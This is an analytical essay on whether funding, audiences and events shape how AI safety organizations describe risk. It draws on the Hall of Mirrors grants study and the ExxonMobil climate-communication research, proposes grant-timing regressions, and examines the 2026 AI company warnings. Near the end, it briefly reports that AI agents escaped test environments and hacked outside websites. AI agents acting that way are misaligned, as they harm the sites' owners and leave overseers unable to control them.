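Without such rankings, researchers have to rely on the timing of grants. The best model comes from outside AI. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied whether grants from corporate foundations are linked to what nonprofits tell US regulators. They matched grants listed on tax forms, where foundations must report every grant above $5,000, to comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Their data cover 892 large companies, which submitted 16,008 comments, and about 11,000 nonprofits, which submitted 52,488. Each nonprofit had received at least one corporate foundation grant and commented at least once.

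The first finding is that nonprofits tend to comment on the same rules as their recent donors. In an average year, a given company and a given nonprofit had only a 0.175 percent chance of commenting on the same rule. The table shows how much higher that chance was if the company had donated in the same year or the year before:

| What the model allows for | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
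| Year only | 1.167 |
| Year, company and nonprofit | 0.727 |
| Year, and each company–nonprofit pair | 0.133 |
| Each pair, and each organization's busy years | 0.080 |

Bertrand and colleagues prefer the third estimate, which is 76 percent of the average chance; the fourth is 46 percent. Nearly nine-tenths of the raw association disappears after accounting for each pair's typical level. Much of the part that disappears presumably reflects shared interests, as when a drug company supports health charities and both comment on health rules. A researcher who only compared funded with unfunded organizations would have attributed the whole association to the money. But the pair effects may remove too much, because they also absorb the influence of any donor who gives every year.

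The second finding is that after a recent donation, a nonprofit's comment was closer in content to the company's, by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation. Bertrand and colleagues measured this with latent semantic analysis, an older method of turning texts into lists of numbers based on the words they contain, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of comments on the same rule. When they compared the same pair over time, the increase was 6.1 percent, with a standard error of 3.5, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. When they compared similar companies and similar nonprofits writing to the same agency, it was 3.2 percent.

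Comments can use similar words to express opposite opinions, so the team also scored how negative each comment was. Recent grantees were neither closer to their donors in tone nor further from them than other nonprofits were. This answers the worry that grantees were using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, but it doesn't show that donations led grantees to agree with their donors.

The third finding concerns regulators, who publish a discussion of the comments along with each final rule. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, this discussion was closer to the company's own comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation. At agencies that usually name commenters, officials also cited the company 33 percent more often in these cases. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending hardly changed these results. They suggest that officials gave the company more attention,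 but not necessarily that it got the rule it wanted.

Joint commenting by a company and a nonprofit on the same rules rose sharply after the company's first donation. This is some evidence against shared ideology as the explanation, because a pair that had always agreed should comment together as often before a donation as after it. In the strictest model, donations made in the year after a comment had no association with it. The evidence on the content of comments is weaker. Later donations had a smaller association with similarity than earlier ones, but when the model included both, neither was generally significant.

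Timing can't rule out the possibility that a company donates just when a rule comes up on which the nonprofit already agrees with it. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", in contrast to "comments for sale". They doubt that companies could time donations so precisely, and describe cases that look more like a sale. After a pediatric dentists' association received $1 million from Coca-Cola's foundation, it stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and called the evidence "unclear". A coal company stopped funding a local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights group, after the branch criticized coal. Such cases show that adaptation happens, but they became public because they were striking, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

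Facilitation would matter even if no grantee changed its mind. A funder that pays like-minded nonprofits to answer a government's questions changes the mix of answers the government receives, and officials may mistake those answers for independent opinions.

### Corporate money and climate texts

There is a longer record of funding and wording for organizations that dispute climate science. Farrell (2015) collected everything these organizations had written about climate change from 1993 to 2013. According to DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate misinformation, this came to 40,785 texts from 164 organizations. Of these organizations, 84 had taken money from ExxonMobil or from groups linked to the Koch brothers, who owned a large oil and chemicals business. Farrell found that ties to such donors predicted how much power an organization had in the network and how similar the texts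 were. In a 2016 companion paper on the same texts, he found that some themes had become more dominant among funded organizations, including the claims that the climate changes in natural cycles and that carbon dioxide has benefits.

Twenty years of texts can show a theme growing, which a single snapshot can't. But sorting organizations into funded and unfunded doesn't show whether their wording changed before or after the first payment. Donors may also have picked groups that were already moving in a direction the donors liked.

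Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, looked at specific claims instead of themes. For 14 conservative think tanks, they compared the share of funding that came from ten central donors with the share of claims that were of each kind. Think tanks that got 10 percentage points more of their funding from these donors had a share of claims against climate scientists and activists that was about 4 points higher, and a share of claims that warming is unreal, natural or harmless that was 2 points higher. Their share of claims against climate policies and clean energy was 6 points lower, but this adds little because the shares must sum to 100 percent.

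Because this comparison uses one average per think tank, it can't show when anything changed. It still illustrates the risk of measuring only totals. If Coan and colleagues had counted only how much each think tank attacked climate action in general, the opposite differences would have partly canceled out, and they might have concluded that donors made little difference. Similarly, a funder might shift its AI grantees' warnings from superintelligence to bioweapons without changing their total number of catastrophic warnings.

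### The same test for AI safety

None of the studies of AI texts covered so far matches organizations' language with the dates of their grants, and it isn't clear that anyone has done so as of late 2026. A basic version would use this regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁Gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Gᵢ,ₜ₊₁ + εᵢₜ

Y is the share of organization i's documents in year t that use catastrophic framing. G is 1 in a year when the organization received a grant from a funder whose calls use that framing, and 0 otherwise. α is the organization's usual level of Y, γ is the effect of changes that year that applied to every organization, such as the release of ChatGPT, and ε is the remaining variation. β₁ measures the difference in Y in the year after a grant, and β₂ measures the difference in the year before.

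If funders only select organizations with stable views, both coefficients should be about zero. If grantees adapt to funders, β₁ should be positive and β₂ near zero. A positive β₂ would mean that grantees were already changing before they received the money, either to attract it or for reasons of their own. The researcher should leave out applications and texts about the funded project, because copied wording in them would raise β₁.

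Some of the records are easy to get. Good Ventures' entry for the Future of Life Institute gives the recipient, amount, purpose and month, which is August 2015. But *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reproduces an announcement dated 1 July that already names Open Philanthropy as a source of the money. Someone who relied on the August date would treat July's texts as written before the funding. Using whole years, as Bertrand and colleagues did, avoids this mistake but hides the order of events within a year.

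The field may have too few organizations for a study to detect modest effects of grants. Suppose 40 organizations receive a first grant and 40 similar ones don't, and the researcher compares the three years before with the three years after. Each organization publishes 20 documents a year, 30 percent of them about catastrophic risk. By chance, each organization's yearly share would have a standard deviation of about √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or 10 percentage points. If events that differ between organizations add variation with a standard deviation of another 10 points, the estimated effect of a grant has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The study could then reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more.

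*Hall of Mirrors* found a far smaller effect on wording, about 6 percent of a standard deviation. If organizations' catastrophic shares have a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 1.5 points. Detecting it would take more than 900 newly funded organizations and as many unfunded ones, but the LessWrong survey of the field listed only 119 organizations. A null result would therefore rule out only large adaptation.

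The problem is worse because a few large funders supply much of the money. If one of them changes its priorities and most organizations follow in the same year, the regression will assign the change to γ, as if it were a general trend. The organizations it doesn't fund may also be a poor comparison group, since many of them work on different problems. Using each funder's share of an organization's income, instead of a yes-or-no variable for grants, would help a little.

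General support also makes a funder's influence hard to measure. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered existing nonprofits general support as well as funding for single projects. A general support grant covers the whole organization, so none of the organization's texts are clearly unrelated to it. If an organization receives this support every year, it has no unfunded years for comparison, and α absorbs any influence the funder has.

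Some donors also don't appear in the records. Bertrand and colleagues could not trace gifts that companies or their executives made directly. Donor-advised funds, which let a donor recommend grants from an account at another charity, cause a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute planned to pay its 2015 grants through one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The institute said publicly that most of the money came from Elon Musk, but a researcher using only tax forms would probably have recorded the community foundation as the donor.

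Language can also spread when staff move between organizations. Daniel Dewey helped the institute run the 2015 competition and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for risks from advanced AI. If the two organizations wrote alike afterwards, his move could be part of the reason. If he moved in the same year as the grant, the regression's estimate of the grant's effect would include the effect of his move. With a list of staff who moved between funders and grantees, a researcher could check how much the result depends on the pairs of organizations that shared staff.

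### Whether funding ties the field to AI companies

Some critics think AI safety's funding makes the field too friendly to the companies it should restrain. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes this criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Williams also objects to the movement's willingness to let AI take over the future, and wants humanists to lead instead.

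This differs from Kayser-Bril's older complaint that talk of extinction serves the industry. AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Williams, also published an essay in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety accused utilitarians at AI companies of being ready to risk human extinction. So some of the criticism now comes from people who use catastrophic framing themselves.

If Kayser-Bril is right, industry funding should be associated with more catastrophic language. If Williams is right, grantees might warn of catastrophe as strongly as ever while asking for less, such as voluntary tests instead of a halt. Counting warnings could at best test Kayser-Bril's claim. To test Williams's, researchers would have to code what each organization demands and check whether its demands weaken after it takes money from people with a stake in AI companies.

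Defenders can point out that the concern is older than most of the money. The Future of Life Institute issued its call in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and six years before Anthropic was founded. That is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the fear, but Williams is criticizing what the movement has become.

They can also point to grantees that opposed the industry. The institute called for a pause in AI training in 2023, though Elon Musk, its main donor in 2015, had gone on to co-found OpenAI. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Musk had left OpenAI by then and had his own reasons to want it to slow down. A better test would be whether a grantee makes a demand that would cost a current donor money.

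Some funders limit their own influence. In the NSF program, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews, but NSF chose the winners, and employees of the two funders could not take part in proposals. Grantees had to acknowledge both funders in their publications. This disclosure addresses part of the problem in *Hall of Mirrors*, where regulators often didn't know who had paid whom, but it does nothing about criticism that a grantee decides not to publish. To detect that silence, a researcher would have to compare how funded and unfunded organizations responded to the same event, such as a company weakening its safety policy, and count those that said nothing.

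## Audiences, events and changes of belief as explanations

An AI safety organization writes for voters, customers, investors and courts as well as funders, and it may describe risk differently to each. An audience test compares what one organization tells different readers at the same time, for example in submissions to two governments. A difference between these texts probably comes from the reader, the kind of document or the writer, whereas a change over several years has many more possible causes.

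Describing risk differently to different audiences doesn't prove that an organization is dishonest. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023, and analyzed newspaper articles and social media posts. They concluded that people use frames partly to communicate across groups, such as colleagues, friends and family. An engineer who uses technical terms with colleagues and talks about runaway machines with family may only want to be understood. To show that an organization misled someone, a researcher has to show that its texts contradict each other, not just that their wording differs.

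### ExxonMobil's papers and its advertisements

The best model for an audience test comes from research on climate change. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) studied 187 texts from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company the two formed by merging in 1999. Some were advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion pieces) in the *New York Times*. Supran and Oreskes recorded whether each text acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans, and that it is serious. They also recorded doubts that it could be solved at an acceptable cost.

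One of the two researchers coded every document, and both independently coded a random 36. They agreed on 93 percent of the passages about whether warming is real and human-caused, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. They also allowed for what scientists knew at the time. They counted doubt that the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that humans were responsible as reasonable until 1995, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first reached those conclusions in those years. Researchers studying AI would need similar dates, and would struggle to find any that both sides accept.

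| Type of text | Number | Acknowledged human-caused warming, among those taking a position | Doubted that it could be solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 39 of 47 (83%) | 3% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 9% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 23 of 35 (66%) | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 3 of 26 (12%) | 64% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position on human-caused warming, 21 (81 percent) expressed only doubt. The advertorials reached millions of readers, while other authors had cited the typical peer-reviewed paper 21 times, which suggests it had tens or hundreds of readers. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public.

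The internal documents are a weaker comparison than they appear in the table, because all but two date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. Their result also depends on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17 percent of the internal documents that took a position simply acknowledged human-caused warming, 61 percent mixed acknowledgment with doubt, and 22 percent expressed only doubt, still far below the advertorials' 81 percent. The peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison, because the company's scientists were publishing them in the same years as many of the advertorials.

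### The company's objections

In 2020 Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, published a critique in the same journal. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he objected that the study contrasted Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's research, although the companies were separate until 1999. He also complained that the advertorials were a tiny sample "cherry-picked" by Greenpeace.

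The first objection is serious, because testing whether an organization tells different audiences different things requires comparing that organization's own statements. The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign*, an opinion piece that sides with the company, attributes 70 percent of the public documents to Mobil and over 95 percent of the internal ones to Exxon. Differences between two companies' statements don't necessarily mean that either company told different people different things.

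In their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran and Oreskes answered that they had attributed every advertorial to the right company, and that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. That argument is about blame and doesn't fix the comparison. Their better evidence is a 1983 Mobil report, which shows that Mobil knew about the science before it advertised doubts about it. The report described how a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the world by 3 to 6°F, and warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

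ExxonMobil also continued to express doubt in its advertising after the merger. Supran and Oreskes cite a 2000 advertorial that dismissed climate models as unreliable, and three from 2007 that stressed uncertainty while acknowledging "the risks of climate change". One company ran all four, in years when its scientists took human-caused warming for granted in their published papers.

*Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) responds to the complaint about sampling with a search for more advertisements. Most of the 1,448 examined had nothing to do with climate. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 (72 percent) expressed doubt. From 1972 to 2009, 31 of the 61 that took a position did so (51 percent). The first sample had therefore somewhat exaggerated the share expressing doubt, but the contrast with the scientific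 papers remained.

Oreskes and Supran (2017) say in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* that ExxonMobil itself had been selective. The company cited a handful of sentences from two advertorials to refute the study, which had already included both.

The company also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor, to review the study. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports her complaint that the coders should have been outsiders who didn't know the study's purpose. The researchers did the coding themselves, and Oreskes had already tweeted in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil had commissioned the review for use in lawsuits and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it.

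Neuendorf still has a point, because a high alpha can't rule out a bias that both coders share. Such a bias is unlikely to have produced a gap as wide as the one between 83 and 12 percent, but coders with no opinion on Exxon could have checked this. A study of AI safety organizations should recruit such coders from the start, because people who volunteer to read hundreds of pages about extinction usually have a view on the subject.

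### How "risk" replaced "global warming"

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, used software to find the words that most distinguished 76 advertorials from the company's internal documents and peer-reviewed papers. "Risk" or "risks" appeared 49 times in the advertorials and 7 times in the internal documents. The internal documents were about twice as long in total, so the term was about 14 times as common per word in the advertorials. "Fossil fuel" was about eight times as common in the internal documents.

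The advertorials also changed over time. These are the numbers of mentions in Mobil's advertorials, published before the merger, and in ExxonMobil's, published after it. The two sets are about the same length.

| Term | Mobil | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 21 | 2 |
| Risk(s) | 3 | 46 |
| Demand | 8 | 32 |

Supran and Oreskes conclude that the word "risk" let the company acknowledge a problem without admitting that its products were causing it, because a risk may never happen. Someone who only counted the word would conclude nearly the opposite, that the company had started to warn the public about climate change. In Supran and Oreskes's reading, "demand" moved the responsibility to customers. Of the 15 advertorials from 2005 onward that acknowledged human-caused warming, 14 did so only by implication, mostly by discussing energy efficiency and new technology.

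In Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity*, Supran compares this with the tobacco companies, which began speaking of the "risks" of smoking in the 1990s, when they faced lawsuits. Using the word let a company avoid a charge of denial without admitting guilt. ExxonMobil's spokesman called the study "part of a litigation strategy". He pointed to money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which also supports groups involved in climate lawsuits, and to Oreskes' work for a law firm that sues oil companies. She had billed that firm for 3.5 hours. Anyone can repeat the word counts, regardless of who funded them, but the counts alone can't show why the company chose the word.

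OpenAI's web articles also used "risk" far more often in 2024 than in 2022. The word is ambiguous there too, since it can introduce a warning or make a known harm sound hypothetical.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Advertisements suit the audience test because an organization can run several at once and choose who sees each. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2025, began with a six-figure campaign about advanced AI, with different messages for different political audiences. It also runs a website that counts jobs lost to AI, and it has criticized Meta and OpenAI for failing to protect children. In November 2026 it joined other nonprofits in a lawsuit to freeze development of new models, warning of "catastrophic" risk. A coder would label the Alliance's framing near-term after reading only the jobs website, but catastrophic after reading only the lawsuit.

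To run the test on the Alliance, a researcher would collect the advertisements from the same weeks and code the demand separately from the harm, as with policy submissions. If the demand is for the same law in every version but the harm differs, the Alliance is fitting its argument to the reader. Advertisers also tend to try several versions and keep whichever gets the most response, so the wording they keep may reflect the readers' worries more than the staff's.

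Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of adaptation in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

To find out which messages work better, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last and ranked worst or second worst in most groups, though they came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

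Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance differences between respondents matter little. The choice of messages matters much more, because each theme had only three. A single message about an AI therapist that made the user doubt what was real lowered the mental health theme's score. One badly written sentence about extinction could have done the same to the existential risk theme. Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than existential risk, so the prospect of mass death doesn't seem to explain existential risk's lower score.

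The method also measures only preferences between messages. The extinction theme could rank last and still persuade many people, and nobody counted how many respondents signed a petition or called a politician. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job to political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So the theme with the highest score may not move anyone to act.

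Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, accept that AI could cause human extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children because public concern about those could create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. An organization that took this advice would shift its public texts from catastrophic to near-term framing without changing its beliefs or aims. Its grant applications and its staff's posts on specialist forums would probably still mention extinction, so a researcher could detect the difference by comparing them with its advertisements from the same months.

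### Investors, and leaders who speak for themselves

Investors are an unusual audience because the law largely determines what a company must tell them. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks of buying them, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list even remote dangers. Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares is useful for comparison with its website, but a warning of catastrophe in such a document is weak evidence of how likely the company's executives think catastrophe is, because a lawyer may have included it only as a precaution.

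An omission would be more informative, since the company would be taking a legal risk. A warning that describes a specific way its own models could escape control would also be more informative than a general remark that AI might cause harm. The researcher should also compare the risk section with the description of the business in the same filing. Both have the same date and readers, but the company writes the risk section to limit its liability and the business description to attract buyers.

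ExxonMobil tried this kind of comparison on its opponents. When San Mateo County in California sued oil companies in 2017, it put the chance of a "devastating" flood there before 2050 at 93 percent. In bond documents from 2014 and 2016, however, the county had told investors that it "is unable to predict" whether rising seas or flooding from a major storm would occur, Legal Newsline reports. ExxonMobil concluded that the county didn't believe its own lawsuit. But the county had reason to stress the danger when suing and to play it down when borrowing, so the contrast doesn't show which text was closer to what officials thought.

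A company's leaders and its official pages can also describe risk differently. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, while none of the versions of OpenAI's mission statement in its tax filings names any harm. Genre explains part of this difference, because a mission statement describes what an organization hopes to do. Official texts can also be alarming. One example is OpenAI's November 2025 post on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute recorded in its indicator on extreme-risk transparency.

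The codebook needs a field for the speaker, with separate values for the organization, a leader speaking personally and any other employee. If a chief executive warns of extinction in interviews but the company never mentions it on its product pages, the researcher should report the two results separately, because an average would not accurately describe either one.

### What each explanation predicts

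When an organization's public language changes, adaptation to an audience is only one possible reason. The staff may have seen new evidence about AI, or changed their minds after hearing an argument. Different people may have joined. Lawyers may have asked for new wording, or the company may hope to profit from it. These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When public language changes | Private compared with public statements | People with no stake in the organization |
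|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Soon after a test result or an incident | Both change in the same direction | They become more worried too, if they can see the evidence |
| Changed beliefs without new evidence | At any time, often one person at a time | Private statements probably change first | No change unless the same argument persuades them |
| Staff turnover | After people arrive or leave | Each person's statements stay consistent | No change |
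| Legal exposure | Around a lawsuit, a new law or a share sale | Only public statements change | No change |
| Commercial or political advantage | Before a sale, an election or a vote on a bill | Public statements are more extreme than private ones, or less | No change |

Several explanations can be true at once. A laboratory accident may frighten the staff, prompt a lawsuit and worry customers in the same week. A company may also have had the evidence for months before outsiders learn of it, and its warnings will then seem unprompted.

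Departures can raise the number of public warnings even if nobody becomes more worried. An employee who kept quiet while working at a company may speak freely after resigning. The resignation also leaves the remaining staff slightly less worried on average. A researcher can detect this effect by following named people instead of organizations.

### The warnings of September and October 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said the most advanced American models were powerful enough to be dangerous. They wanted governments to regulate such models and independent testers to examine them before release. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), they made their case in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations. By mid-October the warnings included a call to "pace the frontier", meaning that companies should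 coordinate to slow AI progress.

Critics gave three main explanations. The first is that warnings help sell the product, because saying an AI could kill everyone implies that it is also capable enough to do useful work. The second is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a dispute described in the first section. The third is regulatory capture, in which companies help write rules that keep out their competitors. If only a few large, well-connected companies seem fit to handle a dangerous technology, the rules may favor them.

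Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News story, that the companies seemed to want public favor and a say in their own safety rules. Both companies were expected to sell shares to the public, and the US midterm elections were approaching. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," said Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She thought Silicon Valley found it more comfortable to discuss unproven threats than surveillance, data centers, hacking incidents or AI in war.

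The timing fits these explanations, but each has a problem. A company can advertise a capable product without warning that it might kill people, and such a warning could also scare off customers and investors. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, existential risk is about the worst theme for winning over ordinary Americans. Regulatory capture requires a government willing to regulate, and President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". The companies might still have hoped to influence a later Congress or set the standards for voluntary testing. But Anthropic pointed out that it had been asking for regulation for several years, so that demand didn't begin with the plan to sell shares.

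Shoker's explanation is harder to dismiss, because the companies had just been embarrassed over the summer when their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked into outside websites. But those incidents are also among the best evidence that companies struggle to control their systems. Executives who warn of superintelligence without mentioning the incidents may be changing the subject, while those who cite them in a warning about future AI are drawing attention to them. A coder could use the codebook's evidence field to distinguish these two kinds of warning.

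### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls all three explanations "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

For the first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or higher. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A third pioneer of the field, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so a commercial interest in AI doesn't always lead people to warn about its risks.

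The survey is good evidence that the fear isn't a corporate invention. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no comparable figure for company employees and because worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Hinton is an awkward example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the dangers.

Alexander lists other people who left AI companies over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and called for a pause, probably giving up millions as well. People seldom give up that much money to support a marketing campaign, so these cases are strong evidence of sincerity. We can't infer from them what the typical employee believes, because the most worried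 employees are the most likely to leave.

The evidence for his second point is the closest thing in this dispute to ExxonMobil's internal documents. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, wasn't working in the technology industry in October 2013, when he took part in a long strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and others worried about superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about getting AI organizations to cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race between AI developers.

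Amodei was no less alarmed in private, or before he had anything to sell, so it is very unlikely that he invented the fear for Anthropic's benefit. But this evidence is about one man, and the same story shows that his colleagues differed. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. OpenAI as a whole therefore had no single private belief to compare with its public statements.

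### Why the emphasis changed in September

A belief that Amodei has held since 2013 can't by itself explain why he spoke more urgently in September 2026. Alexander's evidence shows that Amodei was probably sincere, but a sincere person can still choose a profitable moment to speak. The general desire for profit that critics point to doesn't explain the timing either, because both companies wanted customers and influence long before 2026. Only the elections and the planned share sales explain it, and someone influenced by them could also be afraid of the risks.

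Staff turnover explains little about the chief executives, because Amodei and Altman held their jobs before and after the change, but it may explain some of the pressure on them. Employees of several AI companies had already asked the US government in July for help slowing development, and Coxon's resignation drew more attention to the subject. ABC News reports that the companies used his post to present themselves as cautious. They may also have been responding to their own worried staff.

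Legal exposure is a poor explanation for the speeches. A lawyer would rarely advise a chief executive to call the company's product dangerous, since anyone who later sues can quote the remark. Legal exposure explains the wording of securities filings much better. Speeches and filings could therefore become more alarming in the same months for different reasons, and a combined count would not show this.

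New evidence probably explains much of the change. The hacking incidents came shortly before the warnings and made loss of control less hypothetical. OpenAI also said it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Because a pause costs money, it is better evidence of concern than a speech, but how much better depends on how long it lasted and whether the company had other reasons for it. We lack a comparison of outsiders' views before and after the incidents. Alexander thinks the figures in the 2024 survey would be higher now, but that is a guess until someone repeats the survey with the same questions.

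Google offers a partial test of the financial explanation, because its parent company sold shares to the public long ago. If its leaders became equally alarmed in the same weeks, the planned share sales can't be the main reason for the alarm. If they didn't, the result is harder to interpret, because Google may have had less to gain from speaking out, or its researchers may have seen less that frightened them.
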